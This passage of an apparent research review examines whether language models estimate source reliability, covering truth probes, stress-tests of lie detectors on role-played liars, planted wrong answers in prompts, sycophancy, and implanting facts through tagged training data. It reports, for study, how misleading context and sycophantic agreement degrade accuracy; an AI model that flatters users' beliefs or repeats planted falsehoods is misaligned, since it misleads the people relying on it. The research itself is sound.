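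score = t(claim) + r(document)

Here t is higher for true claims and r is higher for reliable documents. If every test statement appears in the same kind of document, r is the same for all of them and cancels out of every comparison, so the AUC could be perfect whether or not the model tracks reliability. A reliability signal would move the scores of true and false claims together when the document changes. Such a shift is weak evidence, because Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, report that chat formatting alone changes the overall level of the scores.

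A probe can also reach a high AUC by detecting something that only correlates with truth. True sentences are usually more probable as text, so the probe may be detecting likelihood unless the test includes false claims that the context makes more probable than true ones. It may be detecting style if the true and false statements differ in wording.

### The first truth directions and their critics

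Burns and colleagues found directions in a model's activations that separate true statements from false ones. They did this without labels, by searching for a probe that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small neural networks on a model's activations for labelled statements, and found that the probability the model itself assigns to a sentence also varies with sentence length and word frequency. Marks and Tegmark showed that simple linear probes trained on one set of statements also worked on others. When they moved the activations for a false statement along the truth direction, the model became more likely to call the statement true.

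*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) summarises the main objections. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the first two studies and found that the probes failed on negated statements, even when the training data included negations. They also argued that many properties besides truth satisfy the condition that Burns and colleagues imposed. For example, if most people believe a claim, most people also reject its negation. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the method's loss cannot distinguish a truth probe from probes for arbitrary other properties.

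Later work largely answered the objection about negation, but not the one about commonly held beliefs. Bürger and colleagues (2024) explained the failures with two truth directions, one of which reverses on negated statements. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes on negated statements and found that they worked as well as probes trained on the original statements. The earlier failures therefore seem to have come from the probes, not from a lack of information in the activations.

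### Predicting truthfulness from the question alone

The test closest to the reliability hypothesis uses activations from before the model writes an answer. Joshi and colleagues gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA that Stanford researchers fine-tuned to follow instructions. They recorded the activations at each token of the question, let the model answer, and used another model to judge whether the answer was truthful. They then trained linear probes on half of the questions to predict that judgment and tested the probes on the other half.

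The best probe, at layer 17, reached an F1 score of about 65 per cent. F1 combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of cases it finds, here as a weighted average over truthful and untruthful answers. The probe did no better than chance at the fixed instruction before the question, and its score rose as the model processed more of the question.

The probes' best accuracy was about 70 per cent, which is better than guessing, but not by a wide margin. In a related experiment that used a fifth of the questions, 61 per cent of Alpaca's answers were untruthful. At that rate, always predicting "untruthful" would give an accuracy of 61 per cent and a weighted F1 of about 46 per cent.

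Joshi and colleagues also scored the probe separately on the six largest categories of question, because Alpaca might be more truthful on some topics than on others. The probe beat random guessing in five of the six, so differences between topics cannot explain the whole result. However, the probe did much better on economics than on stereotypes.

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the probe probably detects style or false assumptions in the question. A question about how many years of bad luck follow a broken mirror sounds like something a superstitious writer would ask. Under the persona hypothesis, a model should use this kind of cue. But the probe could also be detecting that the question is hard or misleading. That would predict a false answer even if the model made no estimate of who is writing.

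Later work did find a signal of difficulty. For *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues trained question-only probes on trivia in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted which questions the models would answer correctly about the locations of cities, the birth years of notable people and Olympic medals. A question about which country Hungerford is in gives no sign of an unreliable writer, so the probes were presumably detecting whether the model knew the answer. Models that sometimes replied "I don't know" tended to do so when probe scores were low.

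To check whether the wording of the questions alone could predict success, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained classifiers on text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of each question from a separate model. These classifiers did slightly better than the probes on trivia but worse on the other factual sets. On birth years, the probes beat the best alternative by 10 to 22 points of AUC. The probes failed on mathematical word problems, so the signal they detect does not predict success in general.

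A signal of this kind could account for some or all of Joshi's result. Researchers could test this by changing only a question's introduction, as Lin and colleagues did with "Professor Smith" and the conspiracy theories. The question's difficulty would stay the same, so any change in the probe's score would have to come from the introduction.

### One truth direction or many

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested how far truth probes carry over between subjects. Its main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, an open chat model from Meta, and five kinds of claim:

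- **Definitional:** a triangle has three sides.
- **Empirical:** water boils at 100°C at sea level.
- **Logical:** if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
- **Fictional:** Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.
- **Ethical:** telling a jury the correct information is right.

Probes trained on any one kind of claim worked well on the others. A probe trained on definitions, for example, reached an AUC of 0.99 on empirical claims. But the probes did poorly on answers that the model had changed to please a user, and on a dataset where the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person.

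In the dishonest-person set, the researchers counted true statements as lies because they went against the user's request. With these labels, a probe for literal truth would score close to 0, and a probe for following the request would score close to 1. The probes trained on ordinary claims scored about 0.55, so the prompt had disturbed the truth signal without simply reversing it.

A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one. To do so, it had to favour true statements after ordinary prompts and false statements after the dishonest prompt. This "general" probe therefore cannot have been detecting truth alone, and may have detected something closer to whether a statement fits what the user expects.

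Earlier studies had found that the truth directions for different tasks were almost perpendicular, which suggested that they had little in common. Most of the 8,192 dimensions hardly vary between statements, however, so differences in those dimensions have almost no effect on the scores. The researchers corrected for this with a weighted measure of the similarity between two probes, a and b:

similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

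Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how the dimensions vary together. The weighted measure explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes carried over, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary angle. This close fit is unsurprising because the measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements, and a probe that scores statements much as a successful probe does will usually succeed too.

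The researchers also looked for truth directions that do not carry over from one dataset to another. They trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this until little shared information remained. New probes could still separate true from false in the dataset they were trained on, but were close to chance on the others. In a second test, they erased everything that linearly predicted one kind of truth and retrained the probes for the other kinds. The retrained probes still worked perfectly on their own kind, but now carried over to only some of the others. The model therefore has general truth directions, narrow ones and some in between.

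An estimate of a whole document's reliability would have to apply to many subjects, so the general directions are the natural place to look for one. But these results don't show whether the model was also estimating reliability, because the prompts didn't vary how reliable the source seemed. In four of the five main sets, every claim followed the same bland request for a fact, and the claims about ethics followed a short description of an action.

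### Characters who reject the facts

Role-play can separate the truth of a claim from what its speaker believes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models to play 15 characters who reject basic facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They paired each character's false answer with the correct answer the same model gave as an ordinary assistant.

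In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the character. In the second, both answers followed the character's prompt. Three further tests set truth against something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt made the false answer more probable.
- **Character's belief:** the prompt described a character who privately held a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
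- **Compliance:** only the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model's options were "(13)" and "[11]".

The table gives the AUC for Llama 3.3 70B and some of the probes, which differ mainly in their training data.

| Training data for the probe | Own prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
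| Plain statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two probes passed the likelihood test, so likelihood alone cannot explain what they detect. But the compliance test almost completely reversed their rankings. The probe trained on plain statements ranked the wrong but properly formatted answer higher in about 93 per cent of comparisons.

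The "Did you lie?" probe's score fell from 0.90 to 0.33 when both answers had the same prompt. It may have scored well earlier by detecting a speaker likely to say false things, which would be closer to tracking reliability than truth. However, the prompts named the character, so the model did not have to infer reliability from the text.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe partly on questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer, labelling both answers by whether they were correct. Its success shows that information about real-world truth remains readable while the model plays a conspiracy theorist. The researchers designed its training data to remove the problems that the last three tests measure, so its perfect scores on those tests are less impressive than its performance on the characters. Other problems probably remain undiscovered. On another model, Google's Gemma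 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

### When a conversation changes the truth signal

A sentence or two of context can change a probe's score. Schouten and colleagues placed a premise such as "Four children are playing in some water" before a claim such as "The children are wet". The probes' scores changed after relevant premises, as they should, but also after unrelated premises and strings of random characters. A change in score after dubious text therefore does not by itself show that the model represents the text as dubious.

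Longer conversations can reverse the signal. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on general yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3 27B, an earlier Google model. They included a prompt that told the model to give the opposite of every answer, so that the direction would not simply follow the model's behaviour. They then inserted a ready-made conversation in which an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. At several points they measured how much higher the probe scored the factual answer than the false one:

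margin = Σ [score(factual answer) − score(false answer)]

The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic, meaning the false answers now scored higher. The model's answers also changed, with accuracy falling from 78 per cent to zero on the chakra questions but only from 99 to 95 per cent on general facts. In a scripted argument between two AIs about whether they were conscious, the signal switched with each change of speaker.

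The results fit an estimate of reliability limited to a subject better than one covering the whole conversation, which would also have affected the general questions. Under the narrower estimate, a speaker can be unreliable about chakras but trustworthy about physics. The reversal also suggests that the model had adopted the speaker's specific claims, since a loss of confidence alone would have moved the margin towards zero.

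In a conversation about consciousness, Lampinen and colleagues also saw scores fall somewhat for both factual and false answers. A reliability signal would produce this kind of shift, but the long context could equally have caused it.

Sturgeon and colleagues found much less change when they prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures. They compared falsehoods that the character would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light, with falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. The model identified itself as the character in every test. For all 15 characters, the falsehoods the character would have believed scored slightly higher than the others after the prompt, but they remained on the false side.

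The two studies used different models and probes, and a prompt that names a character differs from a long conversation. The claim's location seems to matter less, since Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved it from the user's message to the model's. The choice of probe could explain much of the disagreement. In tests by von Klinski and colleagues, two probes gave scores of 0.33 and 0.98 on the same answers from the same model.

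### True within a fiction

Fiction helps test what a probe detects, because a claim can be correct about a story without describing anything real. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on real facts separated correct from incorrect claims about fiction, such as "Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers" and the same sentence with "Tony Stark". A probe for literal truth should not distinguish these sentences, because neither man exists. A probe for the document's reliability should also treat them alike if they appear in the same setting. The simplest explanation is that the probes detect agreement with what the model has learned about a subject.

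This is not evidence against a separate estimate of reliability, because the fictional claims followed a request for a fact and did not appear inside a novel. A model that tracks reliability should treat the claim about Steve Rogers as dependable in an encyclopedia article about comics, but in an unfamiliar novel it should predict names and events that differ from what it has learned. Researchers could test this by putting the same claims in both settings and comparing the overall level of the scores.

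Lampinen and colleagues came closer to this test by giving Gemma a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. The truth signal barely changed when a user asked questions about the topic afterwards. A story about a conscious AI with the model's own name had more effect, though still much less than the conversations. The model may have identified the stories as fiction and kept them separate from its answers. But the questions came after the story ended, so the results do not show how the model treated claims within it.

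Models seem to distinguish fact from familiar fiction more easily than from unfamiliar inventions. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared well-known fictional claims, such as that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, with made-up ones, such as that Norminsk is in Jamoates. They retrained truth probes with one group or the other labelled as true, and separately put claims from each group in prompts. They then counted how many true claims the probe or the model stopped accepting.

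Across 21 models, the made-up claims generally caused more of these reversals than the familiar fiction did, especially in the prompts. A model trained on text about SpongeBob can identify Bikini Bottom as fictional, which would help it limit the effect of a fictional source. It has no such category for Norminsk, although strange names might also disturb its answers for other reasons.

The new probe from von Klinski and colleagues also did worst on fiction, particularly on characters from invented worlds, such as a Party member in George Orwell's *1984* who is asked about British law. The correct answer to those questions depends on which world the question is about.

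### Wording that departs from the training text

If truth signals depend on familiar phrasing, they will be weakest in the careless documents where errors are common. Haller and colleagues tested ten models on true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order or translation into French and Spanish. They used perplexity, the exponential of the model's average surprise in nats, to measure how unfamiliar the new wording was. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, they confirmed that statements with higher perplexity also contained rarer word sequences.

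On the original simple statements, probes of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96. Probe accuracy fell as perplexity rose in every model family and on all four question sets. Haller and colleagues trained a new probe for each altered set, so the drop was not just the result of testing an old probe on unfamiliar text. Translation, however, reduced accuracy sharply without raising perplexity, so perplexity does not capture everything about the wording that affects accuracy.

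The fall in AUC means that true and false claims became harder to tell apart. If typos had only made the model lower its estimate of reliability, reducing every score equally, the AUC would not have changed. The most likely reason for the fall is that typos make it harder for the model to recognise the names and facts involved. This limits the co-occurrence hypothesis in practice, because a model that fails to recognise a false claim would have to rely on the typos themselves.

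### Whether models use the signal

Steering can test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* steered the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log ratio of the probability of the correct answer to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Steering along directions specific to one dataset raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average, which makes the ratio about 5 per cent larger. Steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07, which makes the ratio about 7 per cent smaller.

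These effects are small. The general direction came partly from data on answers changed to please the user, which may explain why it did harm. It may also be a mixture of narrower directions that a probe can read but that has no role of its own in the model. The questions were asked on their own, so the experiment did not test whether the model uses an estimate of a document's reliability.

The effect of steering can also depend on the context. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction along which steering made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras. After a conversation about chakras, steering along the same direction made it more likely to answer "no". The effect did not reverse in a conversation about consciousness.

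Schouten and colleagues moved the activations for a premise along a truth direction and found that the score of the following claim changed too. This suggests that models use these directions when they draw conclusions from earlier text. But the premise and the claim were about the same thing, such as children in water and whether they were wet. A reliability estimate would also have to connect unrelated claims, so that moving a statement about the moon landing towards "false" lowered the score of the next statement in the document, even if it was about vaccines.

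Even that result would not show how the model learned the connection. The model might have learned it because falsehoods cluster in its training data, or truth signals might be a by-product of recalling facts, as in the simplified model of Ravfogel and colleagues. Joshi and colleagues mention another possibility, that fact-checking websites label a few claims as true or false and the model extends those labels to other text. Any of these could produce the same probe results in a finished model, so telling them apart would require changing the training data.

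## What false statements in the prompt do

If a model estimates how reliable the current document is, false statements in the prompt about unrelated matters should make it less accurate on the next question, because they suggest the document is unreliable. Researchers can test this by changing the prompt, without looking inside the model.

In many experiments, false context lowered models' accuracy. But most of these experiments used false statements that closely resembled the test question, so a model could answer incorrectly without judging the document's reliability.

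### Two false sentences before a fact

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama 3 8B, using CounterFact sentences about which language a person speaks. They measured the probability of the correct language at the end of a sentence that followed either true or false ones. Over 128 sets of sentences, the correct word was about 4.55 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones, an increase in surprisal of 1.52 nats.

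They then steered the model along its truth direction, adding three times the difference between the true and false averages at layer 11, where their probes worked best. This tended to make the correct word more likely even after false context, recovering part of the loss, which suggests that the truth signal affects what the model writes. But steering towards truth might make correct words more likely in any context. If false sentences make the correct word less likely through this direction, steering should help more after false sentences than after true ones.

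The main limitation is that every sentence was about which language a person speaks. After seeing two people paired with the wrong languages, a model might predict more wrong pairings without predicting false statements about anything else.

The size of the effect also fits that explanation. In the earlier example, the unreliable sources still get 60 per cent of their claims right. A reader would give the next claim a 96 per cent chance of being true after two true claims and a 61 per cent chance after two false ones, a ratio of only 1.6. A ratio of 4.55 requires a source that is wrong most of the time, which is more like a list of deliberately mismatched pairs than a careless writer.

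### Wrongly labelled examples

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models classification tasks with up to 40 worked examples in the prompt. In one simple task, the model had to label words such as "beet" as a vegetable, a sport or an animal. They compared correct labels in the examples with random labels and with consistently wrong ones, such as "sport" for every vegetable.

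Across 14 datasets, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was right 65.5 per cent of the time after correct examples and 37.4 per cent after consistent errors, a gap of 28 points. The gap between correct examples and randomly labelled ones was 15 points. Random labels contain no false rule to learn, so that result is closer to what the reliability hypothesis predicts. However, correct examples also teach the model the task, so part of the 15-point gap may come from the lack of that help when labels are random.

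Halawi and colleagues looked for where the errors arise by using the model's final step to convert each layer's activations into a prediction. In GPT-J, accuracy was similar after correct and incorrect examples up to about layer 13, then diverged. After incorrect examples, predictions were worse at the final layer than at layer 16 on all but one dataset.

Much of this change came from a few attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. Given "beet", these heads attended to the labels of earlier vegetables and made the same label more likely. When Halawi and colleagues removed five of these heads, the gap between correct and incorrect prompts shrank by an average of 38.9 per cent. Copying a label from a similar example requires no estimate of reliability. The rest of the gap is unexplained, and a response to unreliable text could account for part of it.

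### Buggy code

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) tested Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, with prompts that contained either good code or code with subtle bugs. Codex wrote more bugs after buggy code, even when the prompt told it to write correct code. The paper concludes that the model could have done better, because it did so after good code. It also says the buggy prompts are unlikely to have lowered performance simply by being unusual, because the bugs were common ones, such as off-by-one errors, and GitHub contains plenty of poor code.

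A model can also fail after buggy code because it doesn't notice the bug. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested models on partial programs altered so that the usual way of finishing them would no longer work. On one benchmark, the share of completions that passed the tests fell from 41–55 per cent to 0.5–3.1 per cent. The models' common completions stayed the same in 90 per cent of cases. A model that had inferred that the programmer was careless would have changed what it wrote, so a low pass rate alone is not evidence for the hypothesis.

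Models may also write buggy code because they memorised it in training. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Zhang, Li and Liu (2025) asked models to complete code at places where developers had once made and later fixed a mistake. The models were about as likely to write buggy code as correct code, and 44 per cent of their bugs were identical to the original mistake. Such exact matches suggest that the models had seen the faulty versions in training.

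### A model's own earlier mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied how models respond to their own errors. The researchers gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no outside knowledge or planning, and all but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn.

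The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share of the totals were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They used a history without errors to measure how much of the decline in accuracy came from length alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals rose. They scored only whether the model had updated the previous total correctly, so a wrong total carried forward did not count as a new mistake.

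Even Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, each with more than 600 billion parameters, got worse as the error rate in earlier turns rose, though both were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model that is better at continuing its context will also be better at continuing a run of errors. This is close to the persona hypothesis, with the model's own past replies serving as the text of an unreliable author.

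By contrast, Qwen3 models that reason before answering had stable accuracy at turn 100, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, may weaken its tendency to continue whatever came before. The software also deletes the reasoning from previous turns, so the model starts its reasoning again each turn. Its written reasoning did not refer back to its earlier answers. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

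The difficulty of each step matters too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models could keep a counter that goes up by 1 each turn under conditions where they failed to keep the running total.

### Wrong answers to the same question

Reasoning protects models less when the prompt contains a wrong answer to the question being asked. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasoned before answering. On 43 problems about geometric shapes, they planted a wrong answer, usually the model's most common mistake, either as the user's suggestion or as the assistant's earlier reply. Accuracy fell for all three models, by an average of 39 per cent after the user's suggestion and 37 per cent after the planted replies. On coding problems that each model had failed at its first attempt,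 the falls were 45 and 36 per cent respectively.

Misleading context can often change a model's answer even when the model was sure of it beforehand. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. After misleading context, such as other speakers agreeing on the wrong name, its accuracy fell to 33.8 per cent.

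Knowing related facts helped more. Xu and colleagues scored each fact by how well the model also answered questions about connected facts, such as other details of the same person's career. When other speakers contradicted or distracted it, even a reasoning version of Qwen3 lost 11 per cent of its accuracy on the third of facts with the highest scores and 23 per cent on the third with the lowest. The result fits the idea that a model needs to know a subject well to recognise a false claim about it.

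### Four rival explanations

In all of these experiments, errors in the prompt led to more errors in the model's output. At least four explanations could account for this besides the model inferring that the source is unreliable, and each needs its own control.

**Copying.** Models tend to repeat words from the prompt, even irrelevant ones. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) asked models questions such as "Which country is Tokyo in?" after a true sentence about a different subject ("Paris is part of France") or a false one about the same subject ("Tokyo is part of France"). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

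| Model | No context | True, different subject | False, same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 57.0 | 7.6 | 29.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 80.8 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 79.4 | 44.7 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 79.2 | 73.0 | 55.3 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 67.4 | 54.4 | 38.1 |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 80.8 | 81.4 | 64.6 |

One true sentence lowered the base models' scores by between 13 and 49 points, and in base Gemma it lowered them more than the false sentence did. Without this comparison, readers might have attributed the whole drop after a false sentence to its falsehood. But the two sentences differ in subject as well as truth. A fairer comparison would add a false sentence about a different subject, such as "Paris is part of Italy". To rule out copying completely, the false statement should contain no word that could answer the question. For example, it could be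 a false claim about chemistry before a question about geography.

Copying from the prompt depends partly on meaning. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave models prompts that called London the capital of Poland and then asked for Poland's capital. Adding "not" to the false sentence made Pythia-12B choose London 42 percentage points less often, but hardly changed the smallest Pythia model's answers. Repeating the false sentence once made every Pythia model choose the false capital at least 85 per cent of the time.

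A model may interpret a run of wrong answers in its prompt as an instruction to give wrong answers. Models can follow such an instruction. When Lampinen and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to give the opposite of every answer, its accuracy on general yes-or-no questions fell from 99 to 12 per cent. A model that had only lost confidence would have scored about 50 per cent, so accuracy far below chance is a sign that a model is deliberately reversing its answers.

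A control for this would put the false statements in a different format and on a different topic from the questions. A few false sentences in a paragraph about cooking still suggest an unreliable writer, but they don't suggest that the task is to answer geography questions incorrectly. The tests with spoken languages, classification labels and running totals all kept the same format and topic, so their results could also be explained by the prompt suggesting that the task is to give wrong answers.

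False statements in the prompt may make a model less confident in general. As with the Pythia checkpoints, the model may be reacting to surprising text and not to falsehood, which equally surprising true statements would control for. Irrelevant text can also change the model's answer. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted about 100 words on plant cells between the false capital and the question, Pythia-2.8B chose the false capital much more often, but one Ministral model chose it 39 points less often. Sinha and colleagues' error-free history controlled for length, but not for how surprising the wrong totals were.

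Changing the speaker would be another control. If the model is treating one writer as unreliable, its accuracy should recover when a new document begins or a different person answers. If the false text has disrupted its processing more generally, accuracy should stay low. Lampinen and colleagues measured a truth signal that did change with the speaker, but in an argument about a single topic.

**Obedience to the user.** Assistants tend to agree with a user's beliefs, a habit known as sycophancy. To rule out this explanation, researchers can attribute the false statement to someone other than the user or test a base model, which has not been trained to please users. Sycophancy therefore doesn't explain the effects in GPT-J and the base models of Liu and Chu. Nam and colleagues found almost the same loss on the shape problems when the wrong answer came from the assistant. On controversial questions,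 the models reversed their usual position in 28 per cent of responses when the assistant's earlier replies took the opposite view, compared with 18 per cent when the user did.

None of these experiments combined all the controls. A good test would place a paragraph of false statements about one subject before a question about another, and compare its effect with that of a paragraph of equally surprising true statements. It would also need several wordings of the question, because the wording can change the answer. Fouilhé and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B never gave the right capital when the question followed their standard template, but gave it 95 per cent of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or the equivalent for another country.

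### Less sure or wrong in a particular way

The probability of the correct answer is not enough to tell whether a model has become less sure or has shifted to a particular falsehood. This limits the Llama 3 result, as it does the result from Krestnikov's mathematics problems. In the Pythia-6.9B checkpoints, false context made the predictions more spread out, so that model did become less sure.

Halawi and colleagues found that, on the nine datasets with more than two labels, GPT-J became twice as likely to choose the label that the false rule required, rather than choosing among the wrong labels at random.

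Nam and colleagues found the same when they gave seven open models multiple-choice science questions, each with three wrong options, and planted one of the wrong options at random. After the planted answer had been repeated ten times, it made up between 75 and 99 per cent of the models' wrong answers, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. The models' answers also varied less. Over 50 attempts at each question, the entropy of Llama 3.1 8B's answers fell from 1.16 bits to 0.48, and that of Gemma 2 9B's fell from 0.86 to zero.

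Lower confidence after random falsehoods and a specific error after consistent ones both match the earlier calculations. But Nam and colleagues' models also became more certain when the planted answer was correct, which copying explains more simply than an estimate of reliability does. The clearest evidence for reduced confidence comes from contexts that contain no answer for the model to copy.

A reasoning model may also decline to answer. The reasoning version of Qwen3 that Xu and colleagues tested gave no answer more often when it knew little about the surrounding facts. Giving no answer is much safer for a user than stating a confident falsehood, but a test that counts only correct answers would score them the same.

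### Long conversations and agents

In a conversation, the model's earlier replies become part of the prompt for the next one. An early mistake is then a false statement in the document the model is continuing, even if the user never notices it. The same happens when an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, records a wrong result and keeps working from it.

Suppose an agent gets 1 per cent of steps wrong until its first mistake and 5 per cent wrong afterwards. Over 100 steps, its chance of a perfect run is 37 per cent, the same as if the error rate had stayed at 1 per cent, but the average number of mistakes rises from 1 to about 2.5. Preventing the first mistake, or removing it from the record quickly, is therefore more useful than you would expect from the initial error rate.

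To see whether this happens in realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed agent runs and looked for agents that kept repeating or building on earlier mistakes. They judged that agents did this in about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA, a set of research tasks for assistants, 33 per cent on the simulated shop WebShop and 48 per cent on the simulated household ALFWorld. These figures are rough because it is often unclear whether a step was a mistake. An agent may also repeat an error because it still lacks the information to avoid it, rather than because the error is in its history.

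Conversations show a similar pattern. Nam and colleagues describe work by Laban and colleagues (2025), in which users revealed a problem piece by piece. Models often committed to an answer too early and failed to recover even after they had all the information.

Starting a new session removes the mistakes from the prompt. Sinha and colleagues did something similar by showing the model only its most recent turns, and it stayed accurate for longer. This works for a running total, where only the latest value matters, but not for a task that depends on early instructions. Asking models to check their earlier answers worked less well. It helped Gemma 3 at first but filled its context sooner, and the reasoning versions of Qwen3 sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

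Nam and colleagues trained small models on prompts with planted errors and rewarded correct answers. The models became much better at ignoring such errors, including in subjects outside their training. They did not reliably improve at correcting their own wrong answers over several attempts, which requires finding a better answer as well as disregarding the bad one.

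## Do models learn more from sources that look reliable?

During training, a source's apparent reliability could influence which claims a model internalises, meaning that the model later answers as if they were true. In a prompt, it could influence which of several conflicting documents the model follows. A model could show one effect without the other, because training changes its parameters and can affect any later answer, while a prompt affects only the current conversation.

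Training experiments have produced conflicting results. Two groups of researchers found that models learn slightly more from sources that look reliable. A third group implanted false facts in a model even when the training documents stated that the facts were false.

### Tags that mark true and false definitions

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on questions about 4,000 famous people, replacing most of the names with random aliases. Separate training documents defined the aliases using a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tags were random six-character strings, so they meant nothing to the model before the experiment.

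In the first stage, one tag always introduced correct definitions. If a definition with this tag said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answers to questions about xyz were true of Cleopatra. The other tag always introduced wrong definitions, so if one said that an alias was Socrates, the answers to questions about that alias were false of Socrates. In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases with no questions about them, so only the tags indicated which definitions to rely on.

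The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases. Its answers fitted a definition more often when that definition carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, each with new tags, aliases and groupings of people. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later documents.

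To answer, the model had to combine a definition from one training document with facts from others. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) found that language models can do this and called it out-of-context reasoning, in contrast to learning from examples in the prompt.

The model predicted the definitions' text equally well whichever tag they carried. The tag affected only how much the model used a definition to answer questions. A low prediction loss on a document therefore does not show that a model has internalised the document's claims.

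In a variation, the researchers made the tags less dependable. A tag that was right only half the time made no difference. When the reliable tag was right 95 per cent of the time and the unreliable one wrong 95 per cent of the time, the model internalised the reliable tag's few wrong definitions more than the unreliable tag's few correct ones. The training questions contradicted those wrong definitions, so the tag's record influenced the model more than direct evidence about the claim.

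The effect became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters in Pythia models. This is unsurprising, because a model must have learned something about Socrates to detect that an answer does not fit him. The researchers also found the effect in Llama 2 7B and, more weakly, in a small model they trained from scratch on number puzzles.

When the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did best with a tag it had never seen, second best with the reliable tag, and worst with the unreliable one. This result remains unexplained. If the first stage had taught the model to give extra weight to the reliable tag, it should have done worse with the unfamiliar tag than with the reliable one. The first stage may have made the model discount both familiar tags, and the unreliable one more, but it is unclear why the model would discount a source that was always right. When the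 researchers combined the two stages into one, the model did best with the reliable tag.

### How a tag could affect learning

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. One concerns gradients, the directions in which training changes the model's parameters. If the gradient for a definition points in a similar direction to the gradient for a related question, training on the definition also improves the answer. The researchers measured this similarity with the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

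alignment = cos(∇ definition, ∇ question)

After the first stage, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions, gradients were more aligned for definitions with the reliable tag. Earlier work suggests that training in small batches favours aligned gradients. As expected, the effect of the tag weakened as batches grew and almost disappeared when each update used the whole dataset. But large batches also made the model worse at every part of the task, so this test cannot confirm that gradient alignment explains the effect.

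The other mechanism is selective retrieval, in which the model might store definitions with different tags in different places and learn to retrieve only the reliable ones. To look for this, the researchers trained a linear probe to identify, from the model's activations during a question, which tag had introduced the alias. The probe failed with the standard word order. The model therefore probably doesn't retrieve the tag first and use it to determine whether to apply the definition, although it might still retrieve only from where the reliable definitions are stored.

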